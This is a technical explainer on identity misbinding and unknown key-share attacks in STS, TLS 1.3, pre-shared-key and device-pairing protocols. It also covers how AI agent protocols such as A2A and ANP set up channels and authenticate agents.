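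STS-ISO comes from a different ISO standard than the ISO protocol described above. In the version that Jackson and colleagues tested, each agent computes a MAC on its own name, as in SIGMA. Its failure is mild because A and B still agree on the key and on each other's names. E can change a signature in transit without invalidating it, which leaves A and B with slightly different records of the messages, but the supplier would still credit the right customer. STS-KDF prevents this mismatch because its MAC covers the signature, so any change to the signature invalidates the MAC.

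A list of known weaknesses can't rule out unknown ones, so the researchers also built a more general model. Unforgeability covers only keys that honest parties generated. For any other key, the general model lets E decide whether a signature verifies, as long as the same check always gives the same answer. STS-KDF passed this test too, in nine seconds. Jackson and colleagues recommend starting with this model, because a proof in it covers signature behaviour that nobody has discovered yet. If it finds an attack that none of the specific models can reproduce, they would call the protocol "Not Proven", since there may be no known way to carry out the attack.

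The proofs also predate the extension of Tamarin by Giampietro and colleagues, so the result for STS-KDF doesn't cover an attacker who multiplies key shares. That matters less here than for MQV, where the honest agents also multiply key shares.

### When B settles on a name

STS-ID is open to an attack even though its signatures cover both names, while the ISO protocol, whose signatures each cover only one, has a security proof. This appears to be because the protocols differ in when B decides whom it is talking to.

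In the patent application's version of STS-ID, A gives its name in message 1, and the other messages are:

- Message 2, B → A: 19, cert_B, sig_B(2, B, A, 19, 8), and a MAC on the signature
- Message 3, A → B: cert_A, sig_A(3, A, B, 8, 19), and a MAC on the signature

The 2 and the 3 are message numbers. Jackson and colleagues attribute the attack on STS-ID to Baek and Kim, who published it in 2000. It works like the on-line attack on STS-MAC, except that E must create a new key under which A's signature verifies on the same data with E's name in place of A's.

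But A sends message 3 only if B's signature in message 2 contains A's name, so the attack works only if B signs A's name and then accepts a certificate for E in the same run. In the version that Jackson and colleagues tested, message 1 contains only the key share and A's certificate arrives in message 3. The attack succeeds if B doesn't compare that certificate with the name it has already signed, but fails if B accepts only a certificate for the name in message 1, even when the signature scheme lacks exclusive ownership.

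The proof for the ISO protocol assumes that B does insist on it, because every session in the 2001 model starts with its peer's name. The two results are therefore compatible. The ISO proof also needs only an unforgeable signature scheme, because E cannot choose the key B uses to check A's signature.

The patent application goes further and suggests that A send its certificate in message 1. That fixes the key before E sees any signature that it could make a new key to fit. The results for STS-KSIG, in which A sends its certificate first, support this. Tamarin found no attack on it when E was given only the power to make second keys.

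Fixing the name early forces A to reveal it to a stranger. SIGMA avoids this, and Canetti and Krawczyk proved it secure in the post-specified setting, where B learns A's name only during the run. SIGMA-I looks like the better choice for an engineer who wants to hide A's name and can't be sure which signature scheme a future version will use. An engineer who uses STS-ID should at least make sure the software compares the names.

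### Attacks on protocols with earlier proofs

Jackson and colleagues then turned to three protocols from practice, all of which other researchers had proved secure with the old signature model.

Let's Encrypt is a certification authority that automatically issues website certificates. In an early draft of its protocol, a website owner signed a random token and published the signature in the site's public DNS record. Let's Encrypt checked the signature and issued the certificate. An attacker could request a certificate for the same site, receive a new token, and create a key under which the owner's old signature, still in the DNS record, was a valid signature on the new token. Let's Encrypt would then have issued the attacker a valid certificate for the site.

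Someone reported the problem six weeks before the major browsers began to trust Let's Encrypt. The designers replaced the signature with a hash of the owner's public key and the token. Two years later, an automated analysis with the old signature model still rated the vulnerable draft as more secure than an earlier draft without the flaw. Tamarin found the attack with the new model. The case matters for agents too, because a handshake can't protect B if an authority gives E a certificate in B's name.

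Jackson and colleagues were the first to report a similar flaw in WS-Security, a standard for requests between business programs. In one widely used mode, the client signs an encrypted request, and the server signs its response together with the client's signature, which was supposed to tie the response to the request. An attacker who makes a second key that also verifies the client's signature can replace the client's certificate with its own. The server uses the certificate to decide who may read the response, so it both misidentifies the client and encrypts the response for the attacker, who can read it and pass it on to the client. The researchers recommend signing the original request and the client's public key directly, since a signature on a signature doesn't identify who made the first one.

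The third protocol, DRKey, lets internet routers agree on keys so that a sender can check which route its data took. A dishonest router can re-sign an honest router's signed key without knowing the key, and pass it off as its own. The sender and the receiver then each share a key with the honest router but believe they share it with the dishonest one. The dishonest router could bill them for traffic it never carried. DRKey's designers adopted a repair that follows STS-KDF, in which both sides derive the key from the secret and the two names, and the messages stay the same.

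### Two names on one key pair

STS-KDF was thus the only version of STS to pass every test in the 2019 study. In 2023, *Split keys for station-to-station (STS) protocols* reported an attack on STS-KDF that works with any signature scheme but requires two parties with different names and the same key pair.

Similar arrangements exist in practice. Manufacturers give the same key to a whole batch of Android phones, for example, so that a phone can prove it is genuine without revealing which phone it is. Suppose the manufacturer in our example gives A and a second purchasing agent, F, the same key but separate certificates, each in the agent's own name. A starts one run with F and answers another that seems to come from F. E connects the two runs and replaces A's certificate with F's wherever it appears. A then checks its own signatures, which verify under F's certificate because the public key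 is the same. The order of the key shares doesn't reveal the substitution, because A plays both roles.

A ends up with two identical session keys and believes it shares both with F, which has taken no part. E doesn't know the key, but it can send A's messages back to A. If A tells F to delete some files, A may receive the instruction as if it came from F and delete its own files.

The attack doesn't contradict the 2019 proof, because Jackson and colleagues gave each party its own key pair. Identity agreement also still holds here in the strict sense, since F never accepts a key. But authentication fails, because A wrongly thinks that F took part. The verdict that STS-KDF is safe therefore holds only if no two names share a signing key. Companies that already run several agents on one API key could easily break that condition.

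The 2023 repair encrypts each signature and certificate in a way that detects changes, so E can't swap the certificates. Each agent also rejects any copy of its own certificate that it receives. Once the researchers modelled the shared key, ProVerif, another automated tool, found the reflection attack on STS-KDF. It also confirmed that the repaired protocol resists this attack. The researchers describe the repaired protocol as a variant of SIGMA-I.

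## TLS 1.3 and applications that attach the wrong name to a sound channel

Agent protocols mostly run over encrypted web connections, so the channel between the purchasing agent A and the sales agent B is usually a TLS connection. The TLS 1.3 handshake is a signed Diffie–Hellman exchange that follows the SIGMA design and ties names to keys properly. B can still end up with the wrong name for its peer. In the published cases, this happens because the software around TLS assigns a correctly authenticated key to the wrong owner.

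The IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, released the current specification, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, in July 2026. RFC 9846 makes minor changes to the 2018 text and keeps the version number. One new rule forbids using a key share in more than one connection.

### The handshake with two certificates

Suppose A connects to B, both have certificates, and the key shares are again 8 and 19. In Rescorla's specification the handshake goes like this:

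1. A sends a ClientHello, which contains a random number, the algorithms A supports and the key share 8.
2. B answers with a ServerHello, which contains its own random number, its choice of algorithms and the key share 19. Both agents can now compute the shared secret 2, and they encrypt the rest of the handshake under keys derived from it.
3. B asks for A's certificate and sends its own, followed by a signature called CertificateVerify and a MAC called Finished.
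4. A checks all this and replies with its own certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished.

In STS, each agent signs the two key shares. In TLS, each signs a hash of the transcript, meaning every handshake message so far, including its own certificate. B's signature therefore covers both key shares and B's name. A signs later, so its signature covers both certificates.

The signer prefixes the hash with 64 spaces and a label that identifies the signer as a client or a server. The label stops anyone from passing off a client's signature as a server's. The spaces prevent an attack that was possible in earlier versions of TLS, in which an attacker could get a server to sign a message that began with 32 bytes of the attacker's choice.

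Finished is a MAC over the transcript, which by then includes the certificate and the signature, under a key derived from the shared secret. It confirms the key and ties the sender's name to it. Suppose E has registered A's public key as its own and somehow substitutes its certificate for A's in step 4. B then checks the signature and the MAC against a transcript that contains cert_E, but A computed both over one that contains cert_A, so both checks fail. Even if E made a new key under which A's signature verified, the MAC check would still fail. Unlike STS-MAC, TLS with certificates therefore doesn't need a signature scheme with exclusive ownership.

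As in SIGMA-I, A reveals its name only after verifying B's, and because A sends the last message, it can't be sure that B has finished. In TLS, A also can't be sure that B has authenticated it, because B may respond to an unacceptable certificate either by ending the handshake or by continuing and treating A as unauthenticated. Rescorla leaves it to the application to inform A. An acknowledgement that names A, like the one suggested for STS, would resolve both uncertainties.

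### What the certificate covers

After the handshake, A knows that the other party holds the private key for a certain certificate, but A must still check that the certificate is the supplier's. Rescorla requires every protocol that runs over TLS to specify how to verify identities, but lets that protocol's designers choose the method. On the web, the certificate usually contains a server name, and the client compares it with the address it meant to reach. If the supplier runs twenty agents behind one server name, A learns from a successful check that it has reached the supplier, but not which agent will answer.

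Some companies instead issue certificates to individual running programs. Otsuka and colleagues call these certificates the most mature form of authentication for agents, but point out that they do not guarantee what the program will do next.

Most servers don't ask for the client's certificate. Van Oorschot describes mutual authentication as largely unused on the web, although TLS supports it. People usually log in with a password inside the encrypted channel instead, and an agent typically sends an API key or an access token. Before this login, B knows only that it shares a key with whoever sent the ClientHello, so anything B sends goes to a party it hasn't authenticated. Afterward, B's belief about who placed the order depends entirely on the login.

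B can also ask for a certificate later in the same connection, if A's software offered this at the start. A's answer proves that it holds the connection's keys. According to Rescorla, that makes it either the client from the original handshake or someone to whom that client passed the keys. B can't tell which, so if a company's agents hand open connections to each other, B may be dealing with a different agent from the one that opened the connection.

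### Public keys without names

TLS also works with raw public keys, which come without a certificate, and with self-signed certificates, whose names no authority has checked. The transcript then contains a key but no reliable name, so the application needs its own list of which key belongs to whom. Rescorla warns that this may allow misbinding.

If the supplier accepts raw public keys and lets E register A's key without proof of possession, B will attribute A's connections to E. Unlike in the attack on STS, E doesn't have to interfere with the connection.

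A can be misled in the same way. If a directory lists B's key under E's name and A wants to buy from E, E can forward the connection to B. A sees the key it expected and believes it has reached E. B can prevent this because a ClientHello can include the name of the server the client wants. When only the server authenticates itself, Rescorla recommends that the server check this name and reject connections meant for someone else. For the general case, he recommends a TLS extension originally designed for internet calls.

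### Names announced outside the handshake

Before a call between two browsers, each side sends the other a session description through a signalling service. The description contains a fingerprint, which is a hash of the certificate that side will use in the TLS handshake. (Calls use DTLS, a variant of TLS for data that may arrive out of order.) An identity provider can also sign an assertion that a fingerprint belongs to a certain name. Thomson and Rescorla (2021), in *Unknown Key-Share Attacks on Uses of TLS with the Session Description Protocol*, describe how an attacker can exploit the gap between the two steps. If A and B set up their channel like this, the attack goes as follows:

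1. E learns A's fingerprint, perhaps from an earlier call, and gets an assertion that this fingerprint belongs to E. Identity providers don't have to check that E holds the matching private key.
2. E uses this assertion to offer B a session with E. It also offers A a session with B, using B's genuine assertion.
3. A and B run the handshake directly with each other. Both certificates match the fingerprints, so both agents accept. B believes that it is talking to E.

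In this example E controls the signalling channel, and systems with identity assertions are supposed to be secure even then. The identity provider's missing check looks like the cause, and adding the same check was one of the remedies for STS. Thomson and Rescorla instead put the names into the handshake, an idea they credit to SIGMA. Each side sends a SHA-256 hash of its own identity assertion in a new extension, external_id_hash. The Finished message covers the extension, so E can't change it. B receives the hash of A's assertion where it expects the hash of E's, and ends the handshake.

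To stay compatible with older software, B may still accept a connection without the extension, which leaves B as exposed as before.

E can mount a second attack without controlling the signalling channel. B starts two calls at almost the same moment, one to E and one to A, and uses the same certificate for both. E claims A's fingerprint as its own and forwards packets so that B's call to E reaches A. E must be on the network path between A and B to do this. Thomson and Rescorla call these conditions "somewhat implausible". They seem more plausible for a sales agent that runs hundreds of sessions under one certificate than for a person making calls. The remedy is another extension, external_session_id, which copies a unique identifier from the session description into the handshake. It doesn't help if E can rewrite the descriptions, so the standard requires both extensions where both attacks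 are a concern.

Software that stores keys from earlier sessions may detect the attack, depending on how it searches its records. If B looks up the key, it finds the key listed under A's name. If B looks up E's name, it finds a different key and may conclude that E has a new device. Some programs save the new key without any notification.

The extensions also interfere with a legitimate practice. In some telephone systems, a controller sets up a call between two other parties, and to those parties the call looks much like the attack. Such calls still work if the controller forwards the session descriptions unchanged. A coordinating agent that connects other agents to each other would have to follow a similar rule.

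Identity assertions stop E from joining A and B directly, but E can still open a separate session with each and copy messages between them. A and B each believe they are talking to E. This resembles Chen and Tang's bilateral attack. The standard therefore forbids applications from taking information from the TLS connection and using it in another protocol that assumes the signalling channel has the same two parties.

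*TLS 1.3, Raw Public Keys, and Misbinding Attacks* (2024), a message on the IETF's TLS mailing list, attributes the weakness in these calls to how applications use TLS, not to TLS itself. That seems right, since the handshake authenticated exactly the keys it was given. But an application can't easily fix the problem alone, because the name has to go where E can't change it, and Finished already provides such a place.

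### One secret key for several agents

Two parties that already share a secret, called a pre-shared key (PSK), can use TLS without certificates. B can give A a PSK after an ordinary handshake so that A can reconnect more quickly for up to seven days. This PSK is tied to the original connection. An administrator can also install a PSK on both machines by hand, in which case it is called an external PSK.

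Neither side signs anything in a TLS 1.3 handshake authenticated only by a pre-shared key (PSK). A accepts the other party because that party computes correct MACs and so must hold the PSK. This identifies the other party only if exactly one party besides A has the key.

In 2019, Drucker and Gueron showed in *Selfie* that a party can mistake its peer's identity even when only two parties hold the PSK. Suppose A and a second purchasing agent, F, share a PSK, and each both makes and accepts connections. A sends F a ClientHello. E intercepts it and sends it back to A, which treats it as a new connection from F and responds as a server. E sends that response back to A too, and keeps returning A's messages until both handshakes are complete. A now believes it has two connections with F, but it is connected to itself.

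TLS uses different MAC keys for the client and the server, which stops an attacker from returning a client's own messages to it as if they came from a server. This doesn't help here, because A acts as both client and server. Adding fresh Diffie–Hellman key shares doesn't help either, since A supplies both. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. They also found that existing security proofs for TLS relied on an assumption that the standard didn't enforce, and proposed a model that states it explicitly.

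The problem also arises outside TLS. *Selfie attack* (Wong, 2019) quotes a reply from the mailing list for Noise, another family of handshake protocols. The reply argues that a node that accepts either role based on a PSK alone is "willing to talk to itself", and that this is obvious in a sense but easy for designers to overlook.

When three or more parties hold the same pre-shared key, E can also connect the wrong two. *Guidance for External PSK Usage in TLS* (Housley, 2020), an early draft of the official advice, describes how an attacker redirects a handshake from the intended member of a group to another member. It classes this as identity misbinding, and Selfie as the special case in which the handshake is redirected back to the caller. If the other member accepts weaker algorithms, the resulting connection is also less secure than the caller would have had with the intended member.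 The attacker can do this without the key. Any group member can use the key to impersonate any other member.

The designers of TLS meant an external pre-shared key (PSK) for exactly one client and one server. *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues) explains how violating this and similar assumptions leads to attacks, and how applications can avoid them. Companies that want to keep a single shared key can derive separate keys from it with the PSK importer, a procedure the IETF has adopted. An application can include the client's and the server's names in the derivation, much as STS-KDF does. A's key for calling F then differs from F's key for calling A, so a reflected handshake fails.

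### When a person matches the key to a device

Device pairing, for example over Bluetooth, usually starts without certificates, customer lists or shared secrets. The user decides which two devices belong together by looking at them or holding them. Sethi, Peltonen and Aura (2019), in *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping*, found that most pairing protocols are vulnerable to misbinding for this reason.

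In one Bluetooth mode, the two devices run a Diffie–Hellman exchange and each displays a six-digit code computed from the key shares and two random numbers. The user confirms that the codes match. Suppose she wants to pair her phone with a tablet that an attacker controls:

1. The attacker hides the tablet from the phone's search and gives a second device, in the next room, the name she expects. She selects it.
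2. The phone and the hidden device run the exchange and display the same code.
3. The attacker copies the code to the tablet's screen. She sees that the codes match and confirms on both devices in front of her. The attacker confirms on the hidden one.

Her phone now has a sound channel to the hidden device, which may itself be honest. Sethi and colleagues carried out this attack. For the compromised device, they needed only a full-screen app that received the code over a mobile connection and imitated the pairing screens. They also attacked a protocol in which the user carries a single message, such as a QR code, between a device and a server, and got a network to register the wrong device to the user's account.

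Adding names to the handshake doesn't solve the problem. The phone and the hidden device would agree on each other's names, but the user doesn't know what name the tablet should have. She knows the tablet only as the one in her hand, and she can't put that into a message.

ProVerif found five variants of the attack. In one that surprised the researchers, two honest users each try to pair two devices, one of which is compromised. The compromised devices cooperate, and the honest devices end up paired with each other. Bluetooth allows this because an eavesdropper can compute the six-digit code from what the devices send. Deriving the code from the shared secret would prevent this variant but not the simpler ones.

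Designers of pairing protocols have not agreed on a remedy, or on whether they need one. Sethi and colleagues consider asset tracking the most practical approach. The owner records each device's serial number at purchase. The handshake authenticates the serial numbers, and each device displays the other's so that the owner can compare it with her records.

They call the attack "relatively marginal" compared with the benefits of encryption, and don't expect anyone to give up Bluetooth over it. An attacker who controls the tablet could do almost as much by accepting the connection and forwarding everything. But after misbinding, the attacker no longer needs the tablet, and the user's phone stays connected to the hidden device even if she destroys the tablet. A person who approves an agent's connection by picking a display name from a list has much the same problem as the Bluetooth user, unless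 they can check the agent's key or address against a record of the right one.

### Channel binding

When only B authenticates itself in the TLS handshake and A logs in afterwards, the application combines two separate protocols, which van Oorschot warns against. Suppose A logs in by signing a random number that the server sends. A connects to E on purpose, because E also sells parts. E opens its own connection to B, receives B's random number, gives it to A to sign, and sends the signature to B. Both TLS handshakes are correct, yet B has logged E in as A. This is worse than an unknown key-share attack, because E holds the keys to both connections and can place orders in A's name.

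Channel binding prevents this by tying the login to one connection. Both ends of a TLS connection can compute an exporter value from that connection's secrets, and A signs this value together with B's random number. E's connections with A and B have different secrets, so their exporter values differ. B checks the signature against its own exporter value and rejects the signature.

The channel bindings of earlier TLS versions aren't defined for TLS 1.3, so applications use the exporter. Rescorla requires the exporter value to be long enough that nobody can find two connections with the same one, which means at least 256 bits. He also warns about early data, which A sends with its first message when it reconnects with a PSK. The exporter value for this data repeats if someone replays the message, and an attacker who has stolen the PSK can move a signature from one connection to another. An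 application should therefore wait for the exporter value that becomes available later in the handshake.

Alternatively, A can use the IETF's *Exported Authenticators in TLS*, a standard way to prove possession of a certificate to the other end of an existing TLS connection. A can send the proof outside that connection.

The exporter values don't depend on the client's certificate. If A and B compute the same value, they are at the two ends of one connection, but may still disagree about which certificate, if any, B accepted from A. Rescorla suggests that applications that need agreement on the certificate may have to define a new exporter that covers the whole transcript.

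Channel binding also can't correct an error in B's customer list. If B has stored A's login key under E's name, A signs the correct value for the connection, and B still credits the order to E. To catch the error, A would have to include its own name in what it signs, and B would have to compare that name with the one on the list.

Many companies also end TLS connections at a front-end server, which passes requests on to the agent behind it. The exporter value then belongs to the connection between A and the front-end server, so B has to rely on that server to check the login or report the value correctly.

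### Post-quantum key exchange

The post-quantum replacement for Diffie–Hellman is a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM. A generates a fresh key pair and sends B the public key. B uses it to produce a random secret and a ciphertext that only A's private key can decrypt, then sends A the ciphertext. A decrypts it to get the same secret.

Most TLS connections that have moved to KEMs use a hybrid, which runs a KEM alongside an elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman exchange and derives the keys from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both. The most common combination, X25519MLKEM768, uses NIST's ML-KEM standard, and Chrome and Firefox began to offer it by default in late 2024. The 2026 specification replaces wording that covered only Diffie–Hellman with general terms that also cover KEMs, and leaves the details to separate documents.

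Companies that can distribute secret keys by hand have another option. The IETF's *TLS 1.3 Extension for Using Certificates with an External Pre-Shared Key* adds a pre-shared key (PSK) to the key derivation, so an attacker needs both the PSK and the secret from the key exchange to derive the session keys. The certificates still authenticate the parties. Rescorla forbids combining certificates with an external PSK unless such an extension is used, and he notes that an earlier version of the extension had received less analysis than TLS itself.

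TLS ties names to keys in the same way when a KEM replaces Diffie–Hellman. The KEM's public key and ciphertext take the place of the key shares in the transcript, and the signatures and Finished messages cover them. The session keys also depend on the transcript, so two handshakes with different messages produce different keys.

Using a KEM also doesn't fix an exchange that leaves out the names. If two agents signed only a KEM's public key and ciphertext, without names or a MAC, E could sign the same two values in A's place, just as it signed 8 and 19.

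## How agent protocols set up channels and prove identity

The agent protocols in use in 2026 mostly leave the handshake to TLS. TLS gives the purchasing agent A and the sales agent B a session key, and A usually learns the name of B's server during the handshake. The protocols differ in how B learns who A is, and in how either side identifies a particular agent from a server's name.

Agents can't count on the later conversation to reveal that they have the wrong name for their peer. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 agent protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* and found that most have increasingly mature ways to transport messages and define their format, but offer little support for asking what a message meant or verifying it.

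### Placing an order over A2A

A2A began as a Google project. Its first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), and Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations* reports that companies already use it in production. The A2A specification treats agents as ordinary business software and leaves identity to existing web security. If A orders parts from B, the steps are:

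1. A fetches B's Agent Card, a JSON document that gives B's name, the organisation behind it, its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. A can find the card at a standard location on the supplier's domain, through a registry, or in its own configuration.
2. A obtains a credential for one of those login methods. This happens outside A2A, for example through OAuth 2.0, a standard for issuing access tokens.
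3. A opens a TLS connection to the address in the card and checks the server's certificate.
4. A sends the order, with the credential in the header of the request.
5. B authenticates the request and decides whether this customer may make it. B usually answers with a task number, which A can use to follow the order.

In production, the connection must be encrypted, and the specification recommends TLS 1.3 or later. B must authenticate every request. A "should" check B's certificate, which in standards means that the check is strongly recommended but not required.

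A may not need a signing key for any of this. The specification's example requests contain a bearer token, a string that B accepts from whoever presents it. Under the specification's sample card, callers must log in through Google and share their profile and email address. In that case Google vouches for A's identity, and B learns the name of an account.

The signed Diffie–Hellman exchange, the part comparable to STS, takes place entirely in step 3. B's server proves its name by signing the handshake. A sends its name in step 4, over the established channel. TLS also provides the key confirmation, and the specification's chapter on authentication adds no key exchange.

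The name B attaches to a connection determines who can look up the order later, as well as whom B bills. An A2A client can ask for a list of its tasks, and B must return only those that the authenticated client may see. Ghumare (2026) adds in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that knowing a task's number shouldn't be enough to read the task.

### Signed Agent Cards

A relies on the card for the address in step 3, so a forged card can send it to the wrong server. Ghumare describes shadowing, a case reported by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. If A accepts such a card, it connects to E's server. E's certificate is valid for E's address, so TLS gives no warning.

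Version 1.0 sets out exactly how a provider can sign its card to prevent this. Signing is optional. The main difficulty is that JSON allows many ways to write the same content. These two cards mean the same thing:

- `{"name": "Sales agent", "description": ""}`
- `{"description":"","name":"Sales agent"}`

A signature on one wouldn't verify on the other, because the characters differ. The provider therefore puts the card into a standard form before signing it:

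1. It removes the field that will hold the signatures, since a signature can't cover itself.
2. It removes fields that contain only a default value, unless the field is required or someone set it deliberately.
3. It sorts the remaining fields by name and deletes unnecessary spaces. The second version above is the result.
4. It adds a header that names the signature algorithm and the key, and signs the header and the card together.

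A puts the card it received into the same form, gets the provider's public key and verifies the signature. If E has changed the address, the check fails. A card can have several signatures, so a provider can switch to a new key gradually.

Sources disagree about what a valid signature proves. The Linux Foundation presents signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare writes that signing protects the card's integrity but doesn't settle identity, and Otsuka and colleagues likewise credit A2A's signatures with integrity only. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) counts a cryptographically verifiable identity for the agent among the things A2A doesn't supply. (AGNTCY is an open-source project that offers an identity system of its own to fill the gap, so it has an interest in the question.)

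What a valid signature proves depends on where A gets the provider's public key. A may already have it in a store of trusted keys, perhaps because the two companies exchanged keys when they signed a contract. A valid signature then shows that the provider published this card. But the card's signature header may also give an address for fetching the key, and in Ghumare's example that address is on the agent's own domain. A valid signature then shows that the card matches a key published on that domain, and A still has to decide whether the domain belongs to a company it wants to deal with. Ghumare recommends keeping this decision separate from the signature check, which seems right in both cases.

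The signature also gives no information about the caller. A2A requires a card only from agents that accept requests, so A may not have one. The key that signs B's card is different from the key that B's server uses in the TLS handshake. The two are linked through B's address, which is in the signed card and for which the server's certificate must be valid.

### Credentials that travel the other way

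A long order may outlast the connection, so A can give B an address for updates and a credential to present there. In the specification's example, the credential is a token made for one task. B later opens a new connection to that address and sends the token, so A recognises B by a secret that A chose. Ghumare advises using a different token for each task and replacing tokens regularly.

B may also need further permission partway through a task, such as a manager's approval or access to another system. It then marks the task as waiting for authorization and explains what it needs. If A can't decide and is itself working for another agent, A can mark its own task the same way and pass the request to that agent.

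The specification recommends sending the resulting credential straight to B over a secure channel such as HTTPS. If the credential travels back down the chain inside A2A messages, every agent along the way can see it. In that case, the specification recommends tying the credential to the agent that asked for it, so that no other agent can use it, and encrypting it if its contents are sensitive. The specification doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, which AGNTCY regards as a deliberate limit on its scope.

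### Identifiers without a central authority

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project that Gaowei Chang started in 2024, gives every agent a signing key and an identifier of its own. It builds on decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A DID is a name that software can look up to obtain a document containing the owner's public keys. Chang, in *AWiki*, a slide presentation about a product built on ANP, shows one that begins:

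did:wba:awiki.ai:cgw

Here "did:wba" is the type of identifier, "awiki.ai" is the domain that publishes the document, and "cgw" is the account on that domain.

"Decentralised" here means that no single authority issues all the names. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, compare the arrangement to email, where each provider runs its own accounts centrally but can exchange messages with the others. If the manufacturer runs its own domain, it issues A's identifier itself. If A instead has an account on someone else's platform, B relies on that platform to publish A's correct key.

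To log in, A sends its DID and a signature with its first request. The W3C Community Group describes an earlier form of this login, in which A signs four items:

- a nonce, which is a random value A uses only once
- the time
- the domain of the service it is calling
- its own DID

B looks up A's DID document and uses the public key in it to verify the signature. B can then issue a token, which A includes in later requests instead of signing each one.

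Unlike in STS, A signs before B has sent anything. This saves a round trip, but B can't send a challenge for A to sign, so it has to judge from the time and the nonce whether the login is new.

The service's domain has much the same purpose as the recipient's name in the ISO protocol. If E forwards A's login to B, B can see that A meant it for E. The signed items don't include the key shares or an exporter value from the TLS connection.

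AgentConnect, the Agent Network Protocol project's software kit, now recommends that new systems use HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard for signing selected parts of a web request.

People rarely read a full DID, so ANP also has short names called handles, such as cgw.awiki.ai. Software has to look up the DID a handle stands for and verify that the two are linked. An owner can attach a handle to a new DID, so the current handle rules require a binding_generation field, which apparently distinguishes one attachment from the next. By September 2026, the Python, Rust, Go, Dart and TypeScript versions of the kit had implemented this requirement.

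### From a live handshake to keys published in advance

TLS protects A's order only as far as the server where the connection ends. Chang and colleagues give the example of an agent that rents a network port from another company to save money. That company's server forwards all the agent's messages but should not be able to read them. So ANP also encrypts messages from one agent to the other, inside whatever connections carry them.

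The white paper's design combined ephemeral elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman (ECDHE), in which both agents pick new key shares for each session, with the key pairs listed in their DID documents. An Agent Network Protocol software page from that period likewise describes encryption "based on DID and ECDHE". The white paper's outline doesn't mention what the agents sign, whether they use their names in deriving the key, or how they confirm that they both have the same key.

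The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) has since moved to designs from messaging apps. In April, Chang (2026) described the result as an instant messaging protocol for agents, with encrypted direct messages, group messages and file transfers. For conversations between two agents, ANP's Rust library, *anp 0.8.0*, contains modules for X3DH and a "ratchet", both of which the messaging app Signal made popular. The software kit keeps the older encryption modules for compatibility.

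X3DH suits agents that aren't always running. B signs a key share, called a prekey, with its long-term key and publishes it in advance. A can then compute a session key and send an encrypted order while B is switched off. In STS, B has to be online to answer A's key share.

With p = 23 and g = 5 again, suppose the two agents have these keys:

| | Secret | Public value |
|---|---|---|
| A's long-term key | 3 | 10 |
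| A's fresh key share | 6 | 8 |
| B's long-term key | 2 | 2 |
| B's prekey | 15 | 19 |

A combines them in three Diffie–Hellman calculations:

- A's long-term secret with B's prekey: 19^3 mod 23 = 5
- A's fresh secret with B's long-term key: 2^6 mod 23 = 18
- A's fresh secret with B's prekey: 19^6 mod 23 = 2

B computes the same three numbers from its own secrets and A's public values, as 10^15, 8^2 and 8^15. Both agents derive the session key from all three numbers, 5, 18 and 2. Signal's version adds a fourth calculation if B has also published a one-time prekey.

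A signs nothing here. B accepts that the order comes from A because only someone with A's long-term secret or B's prekey secret can compute the 5. A knows that only B can read the order because computing the 18 requires either B's long-term secret or the fresh secret A just picked.

B signs only its own share, which was dangerous in the signed exchange that Krawczyk analysed. In X3DH, an attacker who learns the prekey secret 15 still can't pose as B to A, because it can't compute the value 18, but it can pose as A to B. Signal's specification describes this risk, and B limits it by replacing its prekeys regularly.

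The first messages provide key confirmation. When B successfully decrypts A's order, B knows that the sender has the key. A gets the same confirmation only when it decrypts B's reply.

Signal's specification also warns that X3DH doesn't necessarily prevent an unknown key-share attack. E presents B's long-term public key to A as its own and forwards A's message to B. A, the caller, then believes it shares a key with E when it actually shares one with B, as in some of the attacks on STS. The specification suggests including identifying information such as user names in the data that the encryption authenticates, but cautions that E may lie about that too.

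Whether the warning matters for a system depends on what that system adds to X3DH. ANP's Rust library has a function that builds additional authenticated data for the first message. Agent Network Protocol's *anp 0.9.1*, a later release, also has signed proofs for prekey sets and for the binding between a DID and a key. This literature contains no published attack on ANP's version.

After the first message, the ratchet derives a new key for each message and deletes the old key, which extends forward secrecy to single messages. The agents also exchange new key shares throughout the conversation.

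Microsoft's *AGENTMESH WIRE 1.0* specifies the same combination, Signal's X3DH and Double Ratchet, for encrypting messages between agents. It also includes a registry and a relay service, through which agents can reach each other without a direct connection.

### Groups of agents

An order may involve more than two agents, for example if a shipping company's agent joins A and B. For such groups, ANP uses Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an IETF standard for giving all members of a group the same key and changing it when someone joins or leaves. ANP's Rust kit contains a working implementation, but the Python, Dart, Java and TypeScript kits do not yet have one.

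MLS comes closer to the STS pattern than X3DH does. Each member signs its key share together with a credential that identifies it. The group key depends on a hash that covers every member's entry, so if A and B disagreed about who belonged to the group, they would compute different keys. Each change to the group also comes with a MAC under the new key, called a confirmation tag, which members check before they accept the change. A new member thus gets key confirmation on joining, but the agent that invited it gets confirmation only when the newcomer sends something.

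AGNTCY's *A2A over SLIM* describes an experimental way to carry A2A messages over SLIM, a messaging system that encrypts them end to end with MLS. Normal A2A leaves authentication to each application, but SLIM enforces it for all of them, using signed tokens, mutual TLS or certificates that identify running programs (described next).

### Credentials for running programs

The systems so far name an agent by its web address or its DID. A large supplier might run a thousand copies of B at once under one such name. Otsuka and colleagues separate several things that people mean by an agent's identity:

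| Level | What it identifies | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | A hash of the weights |
| Agent | A configuration with its instructions and tools | An Agent Card |
| Workload | One running copy on one machine | A short-lived certificate or token |
| Delegated | What someone has authorised it to do | An access token |

Two copies of B share the same weights and the same Agent Card, but they are different workloads. SPIFFE is a standard for telling them apart. When a copy of B starts, software called SPIRE checks properties of the process requesting an identity. If those properties match the company's rules, SPIRE issues a short-lived credential. Nobody has to register each copy by hand or give them all one shared API key. The IETF's WIMSE working group covers the same subject.

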